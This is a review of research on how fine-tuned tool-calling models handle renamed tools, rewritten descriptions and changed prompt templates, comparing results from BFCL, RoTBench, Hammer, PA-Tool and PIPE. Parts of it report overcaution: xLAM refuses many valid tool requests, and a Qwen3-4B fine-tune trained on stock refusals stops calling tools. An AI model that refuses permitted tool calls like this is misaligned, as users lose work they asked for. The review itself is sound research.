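# How fine-tuned tool-calling models respond to changed tool names, documentation and prompt templates

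## What a tool-calling model reads and what fine-tuning teaches it

Tool calling, also known as function calling, lets a language model use other software. The model, called a tool caller in this role, only produces text. An application adds written descriptions of some functions, such as a weather lookup or a calendar, to the user's request, and the model can answer with a structured request to run one of them. The application then runs the function and passes the result back to the model.

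Some tool callers are general instruction-following models with no further training on the tools they are given. Others have been fine-tuned on recorded examples of tool use, which often raises their scores considerably on tests with the same tools. But those recordings contain specific function names, documentation and text layout, all of which developers change. A fine-tuned model may have learned to use the tools, or to reproduce the wording it trained on. Following one request through the system shows why we can't tell which from an ordinary test score.

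### One request, from schema to answer

Suppose a user asks for the temperature in London. The developer has declared a suitable function in a tool schema, a machine-readable record usually written in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "get_current_temperature",
  "description": "Returns the temperature in a city right now.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
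    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "City name, e.g. Oslo"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "description": "Scale for the reading",
               "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The name is the string the model must write to select the tool. The description explains the tool's purpose. The "parameters" field lists the arguments with their types and short descriptions, the allowed values of "unit", and which arguments a call must include. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a documentation page for the Transformers software library, explains that the model sees only this information, not the code inside the function. The name and description overlap so heavily that either alone would be enough to match this tool to a question about London.

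A model takes in one continuous run of text, so a template has to flatten the schema and the conversation into that form. A template is a fixed layout with special tokens, reserved markers that show where a turn or a tool declaration begins and ends. In the layout that Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* demonstrates for an open model family, the schema lands in the system message, the block of instructions at the top. With ordinary quotation marks in place of Gemma's special quoting token, and with line breaks added, it becomes:

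```
declaration:get_current_temperature{
  description:"Returns the temperature in a city right now.",
  parameters:{properties:{
    location:{description:"City name, e.g. Oslo",type:"STRING"},
    unit:{description:"Scale for the reading",
          enum:["celsius","fahrenheit"],type:"STRING"}},
  required:["location"],type:"OBJECT"}}
```

After this come a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the model's turn. The model continues from there, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and writes its call between two more markers:

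```
call:get_current_temperature{location:"London"}
```

Other model families use other layouts. Qwen's *核心概念* ("Core concepts"), which documents Alibaba's open models, keeps the schemas in JSON and adds a few English sentences on how to write a call. The call is then JSON too:

```json
{"name": "get_current_temperature", "arguments": {"location": "London"}}
```

Gemma's prompt contains no such explanation of the call syntax, so the model must have it from training.

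Next, a parser, which is ordinary code, looks for the call. Google's example matches the literal text "call:" followed by a name and braces. The application then runs the function with exactly that name. In Google's demonstration, the user asks about Tokyo and the function returns 15 degrees and "sunny". The template writes this result back into the text, and the model turns it into a sentence for the user. Qwen's *Function Calling* warns that some calls will be malformed and advises developers to prepare for that.

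The parser interprets calls literally. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* describes an environment that returns "Invalid tool format" for any call in an older schema, even when the call expresses the right operation. A model that understands the task but uses an old function name therefore fails as completely as one that doesn't understand the task.

### Trace fine-tuning and its loss

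Trace fine-tuning is supervised training on recorded sequences of tool calls and results. In the usual method, described in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong teacher model works through tasks in an environment. Developers keep the transcripts, perhaps after filtering, and train another model to imitate them. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses 30,395 such transcripts, each containing the schemas visible to the model, the user's task, the calls, the results and the final answer.

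The training procedure minimizes a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts the recorded text. For one transcript it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}(z)} \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})$$

Here *z* is the whole transcript as a string of tokens, and 𝒜(*z*) is the set of positions that the assistant wrote. π<sub>θ</sub>(*z<sub>i</sub>* | *z<sub>&lt;i</sub>*) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to the recorded token given all the tokens before it. The loss is next-token cross-entropy, averaged over all transcripts. If the function name splits into "get", "_current" and "_temperature", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, they contribute 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.81. Training adjusts the weights to push that sum towards zero.

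The schema and the tool results are part of *z* but lie outside 𝒜(*z*). The model can draw on them, but no term in the sum measures whether it does. The target is also an exact string. *PACT* (2026) trains on complete calls, including names and arguments, but gradually lowers the weight on those tokens because the teacher's call may be only one of several valid choices.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores for its own responses instead of on recorded answers. The model writes several responses to the same request, a program scores each one, and the update makes the better-scoring responses more likely. The score, or reward, still depends only on what the model writes. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, train models this way on 3,920 examples, rewarding correct calls and correct format.

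### Reading and recall earn the same score

Two models trained on the weather tool could choose its name in different ways. One reads the descriptions, finds the tool that fits the question and copies its name. The other has learned to associate questions about temperature with the string "get_current_temperature" and writes it without consulting the description. Both write the same call as long as the interface (everything the model sees about its tools, including the required call format) stays fixed. If they also give the call's tokens the same probabilities, their cross-entropy is identical. Under reinforcement learning, identical calls earn identical rewards. Tajdini and colleagues make this argument about familiar names and a tool's position in the list, and Gu and colleagues make it about benchmark scores.

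The argument shows only that the training objective favors neither model, not that training produces the second. Which one results must depend on what the model could do beforehand, how varied the tools in the transcripts are, and which habit is easier to learn. Testing on new questions does not settle which model training has produced. A model that relies on an interface shortcut, choosing tools by a familiar name, position or pattern, can do well on unseen tasks as long as the tools look as they did in training. Ordinary overfitting is different because the model has fitted noise in its training examples and does worse on new ones.

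A model might also fall in between, reading tool names but skipping descriptions. It could match "temperature" in the question to "temperature" in the name, which would work even for an unfamiliar tool. The renaming scheme of Gu and colleagues helps distinguish these possibilities. They replace action names with either synonyms or meaningless symbols, and keep a detailed description either way. A model that relies on recalling the original name should fail under both replacements. One that reads names should handle synonyms but struggle with symbols, and one that reads descriptions should handle both. Real models presumably combine these strategies, and some rely so heavily on recall that renaming alone ruins a trained agent's performance.

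### Sorting the changes

An interface can change in several places, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another. On the weather tool the main groups look like this:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names | get_current_temperature | fetch_local_reading, or the opaque function_01 |
| Descriptions | Returns the temperature in a city right now. | Reports how warm or cold it is in a given town. |
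| Structure and tool list | "location" as a single string; one tool | "location" as an object with city and country; a second tool for past dates |
| Template and output format | Gemma's layout and brace syntax | Qwen's layout and JSON call |

*ToolRobustBench* (2026) changes tool names and descriptions separately. One perturbation replaces the name with an alias or an internal-looking identifier, and another rewrites the description to remove directly matching phrases. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) combines changes. Its mild version renames tools and parameters together, so "Go" becomes "NavigateTo" and its parameter "receptacle" becomes "destination", but keeps the number of tools at 13. Its stronger version also changes the tools' structure by merging tools and adding a parameter that selects the operation. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*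 (2026) includes a much smaller change, which renames a single key in the output format from "args" to "arguments".

All of these changes can preserve meaning, so that the same tool still solves the task in the same way. Other edits change what the tool does. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* also includes a case in which "calculate_distance_by_coords" keeps its name, but its new description says that it only returns a constant, the distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for connectivity tests. A model that still uses it for other cities is wrong and has probably not taken the new description into account, whereas a model that keeps choosing the same tool after a renaming is right. An average over both kinds of change would therefore be hard to interpret.

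*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) rewrites argument schemas in ways that keep the task solvable: a date string becomes three integers, flat arguments move into a nested object, "metric" becomes "SI", and Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. The temperature change requires arithmetic as well as reading. Under these rewrites, the paper's mitigation cut tool-selection errors by 14 to 16 percentage points but wrong argument values by less than one percentage point. So a model can read a changed schema correctly and still get the converted number wrong.

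### What BFCL measures

Much of the evidence comes from the test suite that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. For single-turn questions, the scorer parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which holds the function name and arguments but not the spacing, and compares it with a reference. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) describe the prompt groups in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. BFCL's developers wrote the "non-live" prompts, and users contributed the "live" ones. Some prompts offer one function, others require a choice among several or more than one call, and "irrelevance" prompts offer only unsuitable functions, so the model should not make a call.

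The multi-turn part has 800 items, which are scripted conversations with simulated services such as a file system or a trading account. The model doesn't have to make the same calls as the reference run. According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a turn passes if the services end in the same visible state as in the reference run and the model has obtained every result that the reference run obtained. But under what *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) calls the empty-turn rule, an item fails if the reference run makes a call on some turn and the model makes none, even if the model asks a clarifying question instead.

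The overall BFCL score combines all this with agentic tasks such as web search. According to *bfcl_v4*, in the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, agentic tasks count for 40% of the score, multi-turn conversations for 30%, and live calls, non-live calls and hallucination for 10% each. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can form a single call to a renamed tool. Tajdini and colleagues instead use the 2,501 single-turn items that have a reference call, and build changed versions of them.

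### Drop, retention and the right baseline

Drop is accuracy on the original interface minus accuracy on the changed one, in percentage points. Retention is accuracy on the changed interface divided by accuracy on the original. Suppose a general model falls from 60% to 54% and a fine-tuned one from 90% to 72%. The fine-tuned model has three times the drop (18 points against 6) and lower retention (80% against 90%), but it is still 18 points more accurate on the changed interface. Drop also depends on the starting point, since a model that starts at 10% cannot lose more than 10 points. Gu and colleagues use the same difference in their derivation but reverse its sign in their results, where a negative number means lost accuracy.

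Drop and retention can disagree. In experiments by Tajdini and colleagues, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B scores 63.7% without changes and averages 33.9% across three groups of changes. After reinforcement learning, it scores 73.3% and 40.6%. Its drop grows from 29.8 to 32.7 points, but its retention rises from 53% to 55%, and it is 6.7 points more accurate under the changes. The drop also varies by type of change. With typos in the question or distractor tools in the list, the trained model loses 1.7 points and the untrained one 3.8. The trained model's larger overall drop comes from tests that add a cheaper or faster equivalent under a new name and count the familiar tool as the wrong choice. The old tool still works in those tests, so they differ considerably from a plain renaming.

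A drop in accuracy on a changed interface is weak evidence about fine-tuning unless the same model was also tested before fine-tuning, on the same original and changed interfaces. Some of the comparisons by Gu and colleagues are between fine-tuned Llama 2 models and OpenAI's GPT models, which differ in size, pretraining and many other ways that could account for a difference in robustness. For another benchmark, they fine-tuned Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models themselves and tested each before and after, which is much stronger evidence about training. In the Qwen2.5-3B case, the drop was 2.9 points larger after reinforcement learning than before it. That is a small difference to rely on, given a single training run and error margins of up to 2 points on each accuracy.

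Even a clean before-and-after comparison can mislead about the cause. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mix of their own traces and public tool-use data. It then solved 99.4% of test tasks like those in its training, but its accuracy on BFCL's non-live prompts fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The public data contained stock refusals, which had taught the model not to call tools. With those refusals filtered out, the same recipe reached 84.8%, so most of the drop did not come from the model memorizing its own tools. The "before" model may also have been trained on tools already. Qwen3.5-4B had already had tool-use training when Tajdini and colleagues began, and their standard reinforcement learning narrowed its drop from 10.2 points to 8.4.

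## Renamed tools and parameters

Renaming tools and parameters is the simplest way to test whether a tool caller depends on particular words. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this that other researchers have since reused. It has 105 user requests and 568 tools, and it corrupts tool and parameter names at increasing levels of severity while keeping the tool descriptions the same.

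### Five levels of corruption

On the weather tool, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | Tool name | Parameter names |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | get_current_temperature | location, unit |
| Slight (misspelled) | get_curent_tempXerature | locaton, unit |
| Medium (reversed or random) | erutarepmet_tnerruc_teg, or q7RkZ | noitacol, unit |
| Heavy (shuffled) | send_email | "unit" for the city, "location" for the scale |
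| Union | one of the tool-name changes above | one of the parameter changes above |

The Heavy level sometimes also adds a required parameter with a random name.

At the Slight, Medium and Heavy levels, each request appears twice, once with corrupted tool names and once with corrupted parameter names. At Slight and Medium, only half of the listed tools, picked at random, are affected. The name of the tool the model needs therefore changes in only about a quarter of the Slight and Medium cases, so the average scores understate the effect of changing it.

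Heavy corruption shuffles names among tools, so unlike the other corruptions it makes names false, whereas a reversed name is only unhelpful. For example, the description "Returns the temperature in a city right now" might appear under the name "send_email", and the tool that sends email might be named "get_current_temperature". Ye and colleagues treat the description as correct, so a model asked for London's temperature should call "send_email". A model that chooses tools by name could fail this test without having memorized anything.

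The benchmark scores each call in three stages:

$$s_{\text{tool}} = \mathbb{1}[t=\hat t], \qquad s_{\text{param}} = s_{\text{tool}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[P=\hat P], \qquad s_{\text{content}} = s_{\text{param}}\cdot\prod_i \mathbb{1}[c_i=\hat c_i]$$

Here *t* is the tool name the model wrote, *P* is the set of parameters it used, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the value it gave the *i*-th parameter. Hats mark the correct answers, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Because the stages multiply, a wrong tool name sets all three scores to zero, even if only one letter is wrong.

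### Tuned and general models in 2024

Ye and colleagues tested four models fine-tuned on tool data and two general ones. ToolLLaMA is a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on more than 120,000 examples of tool use. NexusRaven starts from Code Llama, a 13-billion-parameter model for programming. Three university students did the same tasks for comparison. Their tool-selection scores, in percent, were:

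| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA v1 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 44.8 |
| ToolLLaMA v2 | 70.5 | 65.7 | 59.5 | 46.7 | 43.8 |
| NexusRaven v1 | 55.2 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 44.3 | 42.9 |
| NexusRaven v2 | 73.3 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.2 | 59.0 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 84.3 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| Students | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

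The absolute scores are out of date. GPT-4 got the whole call right, including values, on 40.0% of the Clean cases, while a small open model from 2026 gets 53.3%. The comparison between tuned and general models is still informative because, perhaps surprisingly, the two groups declined by similar amounts. From Clean to Union, the four tuned models lost 19.5 points on average and the two GPT models lost 21.9. The tuned models retained about 71% of their Clean scores and the GPT models about 72%.

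That average combines very different results from the tuned models. At the Medium level, where names lose their meaning, both ToolLLaMA versions dropped by 10 to 11 points and both NexusRaven versions by 2 or less. GPT-4 scored 4 points higher than on Clean, which is within the noise for samples of this size. ToolLLaMA also called tools that weren't on the list far more often, 53 times for the first version and 65 for the second, against 6 and 0 for NexusRaven. GPT-3.5 made 50 such calls without ToolLLaMA's training, so they aren't clear evidence that ToolLLaMA was recalling names from that training. NexusRaven also differs from ToolLLaMA in its base model, size and prompt layout, and Ye and colleagues did not test Llama 2 or Code Llama before the tool training. The scores therefore don't show whether that training made either model more fragile.

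Shuffling tool names lowered almost every model's score. GPT-4's accuracy in choosing a tool fell from 80% to 60% on the Heavy cases, even though half of them keep the tool names unchanged. Ye and colleagues found that corrupted parameter names barely affect the choice of tool, so GPT-4 probably chose correctly in only about 40% of the cases with shuffled tool names. Showing GPT-4 two earlier rounds of tool use raised its score for complete calls by 23 points on average, but did not make it less sensitive to tool names, as the standard deviation between levels rose from 8.1 to 12.6.

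The GPT models lose points at the Slight level for another reason, which is that they correct the spelling of tool names. Given a tool named "predOict_aTge", GPT-3.5 chose the right tool but wrote its name as "predict_age". Such corrections account for 29 of GPT-3.5's 86 tool-selection errors at this level and 14 of GPT-4's 48. Counting them as correct raises GPT-3.5 from 59.0% to 72.9%, 2 points below its Clean score, and GPT-4 from 77.1% to 83.8%, almost 4 points above its Clean score. A real application would still reject these calls, but a few lines of code that match near-identical names would fix them without new training.

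### Opaque names on the same benchmark

In October 2026 Tajdini and colleagues ran RoTBench again, with newer models and one useful addition. They replaced every tool name with an opaque one such as function_01 and then applied the same corruptions to the opaque names. The percentages of complete calls that two general models got right were:

| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
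| Qwen2.5-3B, original names | 39.0 | 37.1 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, opaque names | 33.3 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 31.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, original names | 53.3 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 32.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, opaque names | 42.9 | 37.1 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 34.3 |

Opaque names such as function_01 lower Qwen3.5-4B's score by 10 points on Clean lists and raise it by 10 points on Heavy ones. Removing informative names hurts the model, but it does better without false ones, because swapping function_01 and function_07 doesn't mislead it and it has only the description to go on. The error margins are wide, up to 9.5 points either way on each score, but Qwen2.5-3B shows the same reversal. Averaged over the four corrupted levels, opaque names change either model's score by less than a point, because the gains and losses cancel.

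With opaque tool names, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy falls from 42.9% on Clean to 26.7% on Medium. A loss of meaning in the tool names can't explain this drop, because the opaque names had no meaning. Corrupted parameter names might explain it, or the model might have trouble copying a string like "10_noitcnuf", which is function_01 reversed. A fall in accuracy after renaming therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on what the old name meant.

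Tajdini and colleagues also tested both models after reinforcement learning on tool calls, which allows a before-and-after comparison that the 2024 scores do not. With original names, training lowered Qwen3.5-4B's Clean score from 53.3% to 42.9% and its average on the corrupted levels from 36.3% to 28.4%. Its retention only fell from 68% to 66%, so it remained about as sensitive to names as before. Qwen2.5-3B's retention went from 81% to 83%. However, these models learned from rewards, and training models to imitate recorded traces may do more damage.

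### The case against names in fine-tuned models

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking* that fine-tuned tool callers do well on some benchmarks and badly on others. The 7-billion-parameter xLAM, which Salesforce fine-tuned for function calling, scored 79.4 on BFCL, slightly ahead of two rivals. On Seal-Tools, it scored 76.9, while the same rivals scored 91.1 and 92.7. Lin and colleagues attribute this inconsistency mainly to tool and parameter names, and describe three ways these names can mislead models.

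A test may reuse a function name from the training data for a different function. If "fetch_data" queried a database in training but calls an outside service in the test, a model may choose it for the wrong request. A parameter may also keep its name but change its type. For example, "timeout" may be a number of seconds in training and a string such as "10s" in the test. A model trained on names written like_this may predict names written LikeThis with less confidence. These examples are plausible, but Lin and colleagues did not count how often names in the training data recur in the test sets, or how many errors each mechanism causes.

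The Hammer paper measured the effect of hiding names by replacing function names, argument names or both with random strings in 294 Seal-Tools tasks, leaving the descriptions intact. It compared xLAM with its own model, Hammer, which was trained partly on examples with random names. The counts below appear to be for the 7-billion-parameter versions of both models.

| | Original names | Function names hidden | Argument names hidden | Both hidden |
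|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM: correct | 187 | 174 | 148 | 133 |
| xLAM: refused to call any tool | 37 | 38 | 61 | 70 |
| Hammer: correct | 228 | 213 | 213 | 212 |
| Hammer: refused to call any tool | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

xLAM clearly needs names more than Hammer does. It keeps 71% of its correct calls when both kinds of name disappear, and Hammer keeps 93%. Argument names matter more to xLAM than function names, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues found for their models.

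xLAM's failures fit the diagnosis less well. When both kinds of name are hidden, it loses 54 correct calls to 33 more refusals, 14 more wrong choices of function and 7 more parameter errors. It mostly fails to identify any suitable tool, rather than choosing the wrong one because its name is familiar. Random strings could hardly mislead it in that way. On a third test set, Nexus Raven, xLAM refused 186 of 318 requests with all the original names in place, including every request that needed a function with 10 or 27 parameters. Excessive refusal seems to be a separate fault of this model that hiding the names makes worse.

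A control experiment by Lin and colleagues also casts doubt on whether the names in xLAM's training data were the main reason for its weak result. They fine-tuned a different base model, Qwen2-7B, on xLAM's original 60,000 training examples without hiding any names. It scored 91.0 on Seal-Tools, against 76.9 for xLAM and 91.7 for Hammer. If the names were the main reason, this model should have scored poorly too, so the base model or some detail of how Salesforce trained xLAM must explain most of the gap. The masking test shows that xLAM depends on names, but nobody ran it on xLAM's base model, so it doesn't show where that dependence came from.

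### Choosing names to suit the model

General models can be at least as sensitive. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested small general models on RoTBench's levels. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool in 58.1% of Clean cases and 37.1% of Slight ones, with every description intact. It scored 31.9% on Medium and 48.6% on Heavy. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern. These models did worse with misspelled names than with shuffled ones, whereas GPT-4 and ToolLLaMA did worst with shuffled ones.

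Lee and colleagues suggest that the models handle shuffled names more easily because they still look like real tool names. They also conclude that these models select tools mainly by name, but the drop is too large for that to be the full explanation. Only about a quarter of the Slight cases should misspell the name of the tool the model needs. If Llama-3.1-8B had failed all of those and nothing else had changed, it would have lost about 15 points, but it lost 21. Some of the loss probably comes from cases in which only parameters or other tools had odd names, perhaps because a strange-looking list disrupts the model's answer more generally.

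Their remedy, PA-Tool, leaves the model alone and renames the tools. It works from the descriptions, so it doesn't matter how bad the old names are:

1. The model reads a tool's description and proposes a name for it, 32 times over, with some randomness in its sampling. It also proposes one name with the randomness switched off, for use as a tie-breaker.
2. A program gives each proposal a score for "peakedness", the number of other proposals that are nearly identical to it.
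3. The proposal with the highest score becomes the new name. In a tie, the one closest to the tie-breaker wins.
4. The program repeats this for every tool and parameter. If two tools claim the same name, the one with the higher score keeps it and the other takes its next-best proposal.

Formally, the peakedness of a proposal *s<sub>i</sub>* is

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}\big[d(s_i,s_j)\le \alpha\,\ell_{\max}\big]$$

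where *d* is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other, and ℓ<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest proposal. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.2, so if the longest proposal has 15 characters, two names count as similar when they differ by at most three edits. In one of their examples, "get_weather_info" becomes "get_weather_forecast", and nothing else in the schema changes. The whole process takes 8 to 16 seconds for a benchmark's full set of tools.

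The method's score comes from research on data contamination, where near-identical answers across many samples are a sign that a model saw a text in training. Lee and colleagues reason that if a model repeatedly proposes the same name, it learned that name well in pretraining.

With the new names, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 58.1% to 68.6% on RoTBench's Clean lists, and three other small models gained 6 to 7 points. On MetaTool, a test of tool selection with 199 tools, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 43.6% to 60.6% at recognizing that no tool fits. Llama-3.1-8B made 80% fewer calls to plausible but nonexistent tools. The effect on whole tasks was smaller. On τ-bench, which simulates conversations with retail customers, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 9.7% to 11.1%. Larger models gained less, and Llama-3.3-70B lost a point on RoTBench's Clean lists.

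It is less clear that familiarity from pretraining explains the gains. Many of MetaTool's original names are brand names like "Figlet", a tool that turns text into ASCII lettering, which PA-Tool renamed "ascii_converter". Human annotators found the new names easier to understand in 52% of comparisons and the old ones in 10%. On a task of telling similar tools apart, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.5% with the original names and 70.4% with names it had proposed itself. It did almost as well with names proposed by Qwen2.5-7B (69.6%) and with names written by two people with software engineering experience (69.3%). Most of the benefit on that task may come from names that describe what the tool does.

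### Pretraining, fine-tuning or the scorer

Models rely on names even before fine-tuning on a particular set of tools, and research on program code supports this. *When Names Disappear* (2025) obscured the names of variables and functions without changing what the programs did, and found double-digit losses in nearly all the general models it tested. When the original names were kept, models sometimes gave an old output where a new one was correct, which suggests that a familiar name can trigger recall. This is not very surprising, since most functions in public code have names that roughly describe what they do, and a model that learns to rely on names will usually be right.

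Fine-tuning on a fixed set of names could still add to this reliance, but an experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that it doesn't always. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,500 MetaTool examples with the original tool names, then swapped in PA-Tool's names. Accuracy on requests that need several tools rose from 82.8% to 89.9%, and none of the other three MetaTool scores fell. After training on twice as much data, two of the four scores did fall, by 1 to 3 points. This was light training compared with ToolLLaMA's, so the experiment doesn't rule out that heavier training would make a model depend on the names it saw.

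Other results suggest that names hardly matter. In experiments by Tajdini and colleagues, opaque tool and argument names lowered Qwen3.5-4B's BFCL score by only 2.2 points. The older Qwen2.5-3B lost exactly as much, so the small drop probably owes more to the benchmark than to the newer generation of models. In 1,024 of the 2,501 BFCL items, the model sees a single function and only has to copy its name.

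Newer models have not solved the problem of false names either. On RoTBench's Heavy level, Qwen3.5-4B retains 62% of its Clean score for complete calls, and GPT-4 retained 63% in 2024. The match is partly luck, because the two models differ greatly in size and Tajdini and colleagues used a different call format. Still, whether a name is false or merely meaningless seems to matter more here than when the model was released. Developers rarely give a temperature tool the name "send_email", so the heaviest losses on RoTBench are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary renaming.

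Exact-match scoring accounts for another part of the losses, as GPT-3.5's spelling corrections showed. *ALIAS* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a neighboring field, writing formal specifications in the language TLA+. Renaming lowered the correctness of Claude Opus 4.8 by about a third, which would be taken as a sign of memorization in a standard test. But the loss was concentrated in 78 tasks where the grader required random names that were not in the prompt. In the 33 tasks that stated every name, the loss was 7.3 points, with an error margin that includes zero. A Qwen model also lost 4.9 points on renamed tasks that it had never seen in any form, so memorization can't explain that loss.

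Small tool callers often fail to write tool names correctly, even though they are given the names. When Lee and colleagues restricted the output to valid JSON and to names on the list, tool selection on Clean lists rose from 49.5% to 78.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.4% to 65.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. Both models evidently identified the right tool much more often than they wrote a valid call to it. The two Llama models gained less than 7 points, so most of their errors have other causes. Lee and colleagues did not test the restriction on the misspelled and reversed names, where it would show how much of the 21-point drop comes from choosing the wrong tool rather than miscopying its name.

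## Agents trained on recorded trajectories, compared with untrained models

Some agents fine-tuned on recorded traces lose almost their whole score when tools are renamed, although they have more chance to recover than the models in most of the tests so far. Those tests score a single call, so a model that writes an outdated name fails at once. An agent works through a task in many steps and reads a result after each one, so an error message should let it correct the name within a step or two.

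The largest test of this is PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), which Gu and colleagues ran on 16 environments. It compares agents trained on traces from an environment with models that had no such training.

### How PIPE renames actions

PIPE is a layer of code between the agent and an existing environment. It replaces the action names in everything the agent reads, and translates the new names back before the environment runs the actions. The tasks, results and scoring stay the same. If the agent uses an old name, PIPE rejects the action and returns an error message.

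Six environments come from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, two collections of agent tasks such as shopping, household chores and database queries. Each environment has one version with synonyms and one with meaningless symbols. In AgentGym's copy of WebShop, a simulated online store, "search" and "click" become "find" and "press" in the synonym version and "z1" and "z2" in the symbol version. Several reviewers checked that each synonym keeps the original meaning, though some of the synonyms are unusual, such as "decant" for "pour" and "unseal" for "open".

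In a few environments, PIPE changes something other than tool names. In AgentBench's copy of ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, it changes only the output format, replacing the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" with "THINK" and "MOVE". In TextCraft, a crafting game, it replaces ordinary words in the descriptions as well as commands with symbols, so the agent reads that it can "z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2". Some of the losses with symbols may therefore come from instructions that are harder to read.

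### From collapse to almost no loss

The most dramatic losses are those of AgentLM, a family of agents from 2023. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 1,866 traces, 351 of them from WebShop. They mixed these with ordinary conversations, which had a weight of 80% in the training loss. In WebShop, the agent has to find a product that matches a request, and the score reflects how well the chosen product fits:

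| AgentBench WebShop | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-13B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

Gu and colleagues list the 13B model as "14b". GPT-3.5 does better with the new names than with the old ones, so the renamed store is still usable. These scores are hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' earlier conclusion that their training brings out abilities Llama 2 already has and does not overfit it to agent tasks.

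However, Gu and colleagues did not test Llama 2 without this training, and the untrained model might also have struggled with unfamiliar commands. GPT-5-mini, included in the comparison as a general model, also falls from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols.

WebShop is also an extreme case. In the other five AgentBench environments, averaged over both renamed versions, AgentLM-7B drops 2 points, the 13B model 8 and the 70B model 12. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini lose 2 to 3 points there, and GPT-3.5 gains 4. Much of the 70B model's drop comes from the database environment, where it falls from 42.0 to 2.0 with synonyms while the 13B model stays at 38. Agent-FLAN, whose training aims to separate format from reasoning, also collapses on WebShop but changes by less than 3 points on average in each of the other environments. Its original scores in two of those are close to zero, so they could not fall much.

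For AgentGym, there are scores for the same four models (two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3) before and after training. Three of the ten environments show how much the outcome varies. (SciWorld simulates science experiments in text.)

| Environment and model | Training | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| | after | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
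| WebShop, Gemma3-4B | before | 28.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| | after | 85.8 | 50.6 | 75.0 |
| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B | before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| | after | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| SciWorld, Gemma3-4B | before | 48.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| | after | 82.2 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| | after | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma3-4B | before | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| | after | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

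On WebShop, Qwen3-8B keeps nearly all of its gain from training when the names change, which is the opposite of AgentLM's result on the same kind of task. On SciWorld, averaged over all four models, training adds 33 points with the original names but only 13 with the new ones. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B both do worse than before training once the names change. A developer who expects to rename ALFWorld's actions would do better with the untrained version of either model.

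Across all ten environments, the average drop is 1.9 points before training and 8.1 after it. Without SciWorld and ALFWorld, the average drops are 1.7 and 4.4 points. Four of the remaining environments have only 20 or 25 tasks, so a single task moves their scores by 4 or 5 points. Training also lowered some scores even when the commands kept their original names. Qwen3-14B solved every maze in a navigation game before training and 32% of them afterwards, and its score on the word game Wordle fell by just as much. Small drops on these games are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

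In their February 2026 preprint, Gu and colleagues conclude that training on traces "substantially amplifies" reliance on interface shortcuts. Their wording fits the results better in the ICML version, where they write that such training "can amplify" this reliance and that agents' performance degrades sharply in several environments.

### How much training data per action

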